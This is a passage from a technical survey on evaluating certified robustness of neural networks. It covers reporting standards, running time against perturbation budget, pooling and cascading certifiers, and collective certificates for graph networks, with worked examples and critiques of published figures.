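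When the curves cross, any single number favors one certifier even though each is better at some budgets. The weighted undecided share is the best choice if the weights can be defended, because its assumptions are explicit and it uses every input. The margin is better when a product has a fixed error tolerance. In both cases the evaluator should choose the weights or the tolerance before seeing the curves, and publish the crossing point next to the number. This adds only a few words, as in "A leaves 13.5% undecided with weights proportional to 1/budget, and B is ahead from budget 5", and lets readers with a different attacker in mind see that the ranking may not hold for them.

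If no weighting is defensible, giving two numbers, one on each side of the crossing, is more honest than falling back on equal weights. The numbers also need context. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart the dataset's inputs are. They also ask researchers to report computing requirements in enough detail for users to judge whether a method suits them.

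### What to report

A report that compares certifiers over a range of budgets should contain:

- the model, the test inputs, the rule for misclassified inputs, and the distance or count that defines the budget
- the range of budgets, the reason for it, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing the results
- each certifier's certified curve and one shared surviving curve, with the attacks behind it
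- every crossing, the size of the lead on each side, and a confidence band for the difference
- the weights behind any single score, and how far they can change before the ranking reverses
- each input's certified radius under every certifier and its first known counterexample, as a data file
- the distance between typical inputs of different classes, so that readers can judge the size of the budgets
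- the time limits, hardware, memory and total computing time, with the number of runs that did not finish

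## Counting running time and combining certifiers

Given unlimited time, an exact method would be the tightest certifier, because it would leave no input undecided. Few users have unlimited time, so a comparison needs to report running time beside each certified share. Running time can also change with the perturbation budget, so a timing at only one budget can mislead, as can a certified share at only one budget.

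### Running time against the budget

Chen and colleagues timed their certifiers on whole citation graphs over the full range of budgets. Each time is the median of ten runs on a server with one graphics processor. For Dual and the two Poly methods, the time includes both the proofs and the search for counterexamples. Interval has no such search, so its time includes only the proofs.

Interval was the fastest on all three graphs, partly because it did less work, but it was also the loosest. Poly-Max was faster than Poly-TopK. Dual's time jumped at about ten flips, which a timing at five flips would have missed, while the times of the Poly methods stayed almost flat.

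The Poly methods also scaled better to the larger graph. PubMed has about six times as many nodes as Citeseer, and the Poly methods took about three times as long on it, while Dual took more than six times as long. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their interval step and a parallel GPU implementation. The timings therefore depend on the implementations as well as the methods, and a better implementation of Dual might close part of the gap.

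Running time can also fall as the budget grows. On Grad-NN, one of the two MNIST networks that Maleki, Adibi and colleagues tested, SDP-cert averaged 329 minutes per image at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 but 156 minutes at 0.25. The certifier checks the nine other classes one at a time and stops at the first one it can't rule out, which tends to happen sooner at a large budget.

Timeouts on networks trained for different budgets can follow the same pattern. In the 2026 test, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of images for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at 2/255, but on 1.34% for a network of the same design trained and tested at 8/255. Because the networks differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

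Evaluators who publish a total running time for a whole certified curve need to state whether they ran the certifier at every budget or searched for each certified radius, because a search takes far fewer runs.

The annual competition has useful rules for timing different programs. Ladner and colleagues let each team choose among cloud machines of equal cost, some with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processors instead. They also measured each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjusted the time limits to account for it. Start-up took 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. One benchmark allows only 20 seconds per task, so without this adjustment the tool that was slowest to start would have lost more than half its time on that benchmark.

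They also publish cactus plots, which show how many tasks each tool solves within any given time. Drawing one for each perturbation budget would show whether a certifier's lead depends on the time limit.

### Pooling the proofs

A user who can run several certifiers can combine their results. An input is robust if any sound certifier proves it robust, so its pooled certified radius is the largest radius that any of them proves. In the running example, the pooled radii are 2, 3, 3, 6 and 9. Over budgets 1 to 10, the uncertainty region is 1.2, compared with 2.4 for A alone and 2.2 for B alone.

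The pooled curve in that example follows the higher of the two curves at every budget. A pooled curve can also rise above both. In the earlier two-input example, where one certifier proves radii of 5 and 2 and the other 1 and 4, each certifies a different input at budget 3, so together they certify both. The second certifier is therefore worth running even though its curve never rises above the first one's.

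The two curves therefore only bound the pooled curve. The pooled share is at least the larger of the two certified shares and at most the smaller of their sum and the surviving share. Chen and colleagues suggest taking the union because Dual and Poly-TopK certify different sets of nodes, but they give no figure for it. On Citeseer, Poly-TopK leaves an average of 1.79 budgets per node undecided, so adding Dual's proofs can raise its mean certified radius by at most 1.79 flips over budgets 1 to 50.

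Verifiers for other networks often have complementary strengths too. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) examined verifiers based on a wide range of techniques and found no single best one, either among those that run on ordinary processors or among those that use graphics processors. Relative performance varied with the network, the dataset and the budget. They see major potential in running several verifiers in parallel or selecting one for each task.

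A pool of certifiers is unsound if any member is unsound, because one false proof is enough to certify an input. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entrant, searches for extreme outputs and can report that a property holds when it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of 21 tasks for image-generating networks, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, one more than either of the two leading tools, but also received two penalties for incorrect results. Adding such a tool to a pool could raise the reported share of certified inputs without adding any valid proofs.

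### Running the cheap certifier first

Running every certifier on every input multiplies the running time. A cascade saves time by running a fast certifier first and sending only the inputs it fails to certify to a slower one. It certifies the same inputs as the full pool, provided each certifier gives the same result as it would alone.

Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the average times per input of the cheap and the expensive certifier, and let $s$ be the share of inputs that the cheap one certifies. If the remaining inputs take the expensive certifier an average amount of time, the cascade costs

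$$T_1 + (1-s)\,T_2$$

per input. This is less than $T_2$ when $T_1 < s\,T_2$. A certifier that takes a tenth as long therefore saves time if it certifies more than a tenth of the inputs. Since $s$ falls as the budget grows, a cascade that saves time at a small budget may waste it at a large one.

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues built a cascade from LP-cert and SDP-cert. They also tested a pruned version, which replaces SDP-cert with faster variants that omit some of its constraints. The table gives their results for Grad-NN, with times in minutes per image. The pruned cascade certifies the same share of images as the plain one at all four budgets.

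| Budget | LP-cert | SDP-cert | Cascade | Surviving share | SDP-cert time | Plain cascade time | Pruned cascade time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 329 | 191 | 111 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 318 | 274 | 146 |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% | 296 | 254 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% | 156 | 134 | 72 |

The paper's introduction highlights the result at 0.25, where the certified share rises from 22% to 36% and the time falls from 156 to 72 minutes with the pruned version. The introduction also gives 48% as the highest attainable share, which would mean that the undecided share falls from 26% to 12%. But the detailed results list successful attacks on 58% of the images, so the limit is 42% and the undecided share falls from 20% to 6%, which is also a drop of 14 percentage points.

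That gain is specific to one budget. The cascade certifies no more images than SDP-cert at 0.10 or 0.15, and only 2 percentage points more at 0.20. At 0.25, its 36% is the sum of the two certifiers' separate rates, 14% and 22%, so SDP-cert failed on every image that LP-cert certified. This is surprising because SDP-cert is usually tighter. Much of the gain may come from images on which SDP-cert failed to converge, a problem that Maleki, Adibi and colleagues report. With a more reliable solver, LP-cert would probably add less.

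The sample may also be small. Every certified percentage in the paper's main comparisons is an even number, as it would be with 50 test images. The gain at 0.25 would then be seven images.

Similar caution applies to the cascade times. To within rounding, each one equals the second stage's average time multiplied by the share of images that LP-cert doesn't certify. At 0.25, for example, 86% of 156 minutes is 134 minutes. The times therefore appear to have been calculated from the running-time formula, with LP-cert's time counted as zero, rather than measured. The real saving could be larger or smaller, depending on how long SDP-cert takes on the images that LP-cert can't certify.

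Adding stages can make a cascade slower. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues also tried running SDP-cert in three steps, starting with few constraints and adding more after each failure. At a budget of 0.25, the loosest step certified nothing, and the tightest certified no more than the middle one. The cascade with these steps took 177 minutes, compared with 156 for SDP-cert alone. A developer could avoid this by testing the order of the steps on a small sample at several budgets.

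Running an attack before the slower certifier would save more time, because no certifier can prove robustness for an input that has a counterexample. On Grad-NN at 0.25, the attack breaks 58% of the images and LP-cert certifies 14%, which would leave 28% for SDP-cert instead of 86%. At the same budget on the other network, LP-NN, the attack breaks 22% of the images and LP-cert certifies the other 78%, so SDP-cert would not need to run.

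SuperSimple, the basic competition entrant, also runs its attack first. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. A simple attack can therefore remove most of the breakable cases, but many proofs still need a stronger verifier.

The same idea reduces the running time of a comparison over many budgets. Once the faster certifier has found an input's radius and the attack has found its first counterexample, the slower certifier has to search only the budgets between them. In the running example, if A is the faster certifier, a binary search over this range takes at most nine calls to B for all five inputs, compared with 20 for a search over the full range. This shortcut works for the pooled curve, but comparing A with B still requires B's own radius on every input, including those where it is smaller than A's.

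### From certified radii to a collective certificate

Some uses need each input's certified radius, not just the share of inputs certified at one budget. For example, *Collective Robustness Certificates* combines separate node certificates into a guarantee about how many predictions stay the same when an attacker must choose a single altered graph for all nodes.

The method relies on the fact that a change can affect only nearby nodes. In a graph network with two layers, a node's prediction depends on nodes at most two links away. Let $r_i$ be the certified radius of node $i$, $N(i)$ the set of nodes whose features can affect it, and $b_j$ the number of flips at node $j$. To have any chance of changing node $i$'s label, the attacker must make at least $r_i + 1$ flips within $N(i)$. For $n$ nodes and a global budget $Q$, the guaranteed number of unchanged labels is

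$$\min_{b,\,t}\; n - \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in N(i)} b_j \ge (r_i+1)\,t_i, \qquad \sum_j b_j \le Q$$

where each $b_j$ is a non-negative whole number and $t_i$ is 1 if the attacker has spent enough near node $i$, and 0 otherwise. In practice, the method allows fractional values, which gives a weaker but still valid guarantee and makes the problem much faster to solve. With randomized smoothing as the source of the node certificates, this step took an average of 0.29 seconds on Citeseer and 336 seconds on PubMed.

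Suppose the five inputs in the running example are nodes so far apart that no flip can affect two of them. At budget 10, neither certifier can prove any node robust on its own. But with A's radii, the attacker needs 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 flips for the five nodes. Ten flips can change at most two labels, so at least 60% stay the same. With B's radii, the attacker needs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10 flips and can reach three nodes, so only 40% of the labels are guaranteed to stay the same. B has the larger mean radius, but its collective certificate is weaker because the attacker can concentrate on the nodes with small radii.

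Pooling the radii also helps here, but only at some budgets. At 10 flips, the pooled radii guarantee 60%, the same as A's radii alone. At 16 flips, they guarantee 40%, compared with 20% for either certifier alone.

On real graphs, the gain from modelling a shared attack is much larger. On Citeseer, *Collective Robustness Certificates* reports that the "average certifiable radius" rises from 7.18 to 351.73 with smoothing certificates for deleted features, and from 17.12 to 971.36 with Zügner and Günnemann's certificates for added features. The paper computes this radius by averaging the budgets, weighting each by the share of nodes certified there, whereas ACR is the area under the curve. Certifying more nodes only at small budgets can therefore lower the paper's score, even though no guarantee gets weaker.

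Chen and colleagues fed the certified radii from Poly-TopK and Dual into this method. Poly-TopK gave better collective certificates on all three graphs, except for added features on PubMed, where Dual was slightly ahead. Poly-TopK's advantage was larger for deleted features than for added ones. Poly-TopK can compute separate radii for additions and deletions, while Dual has to use one radius for both, so Poly-TopK's lead comes from this flexibility as well as from tighter bounds.

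Chen and colleagues' node certificates generally cover a larger share of Cora than of Citeseer, but the collective certificate is much stronger on Citeseer. They suspect the graphs' density explains the reversal. In the versions used in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Citeseer has about 1.7 edges per node and Cora-ML about 2.8. A flip in a sparser graph can usually affect fewer nodes, so an attacker needs more flips to threaten the same share of nodes.
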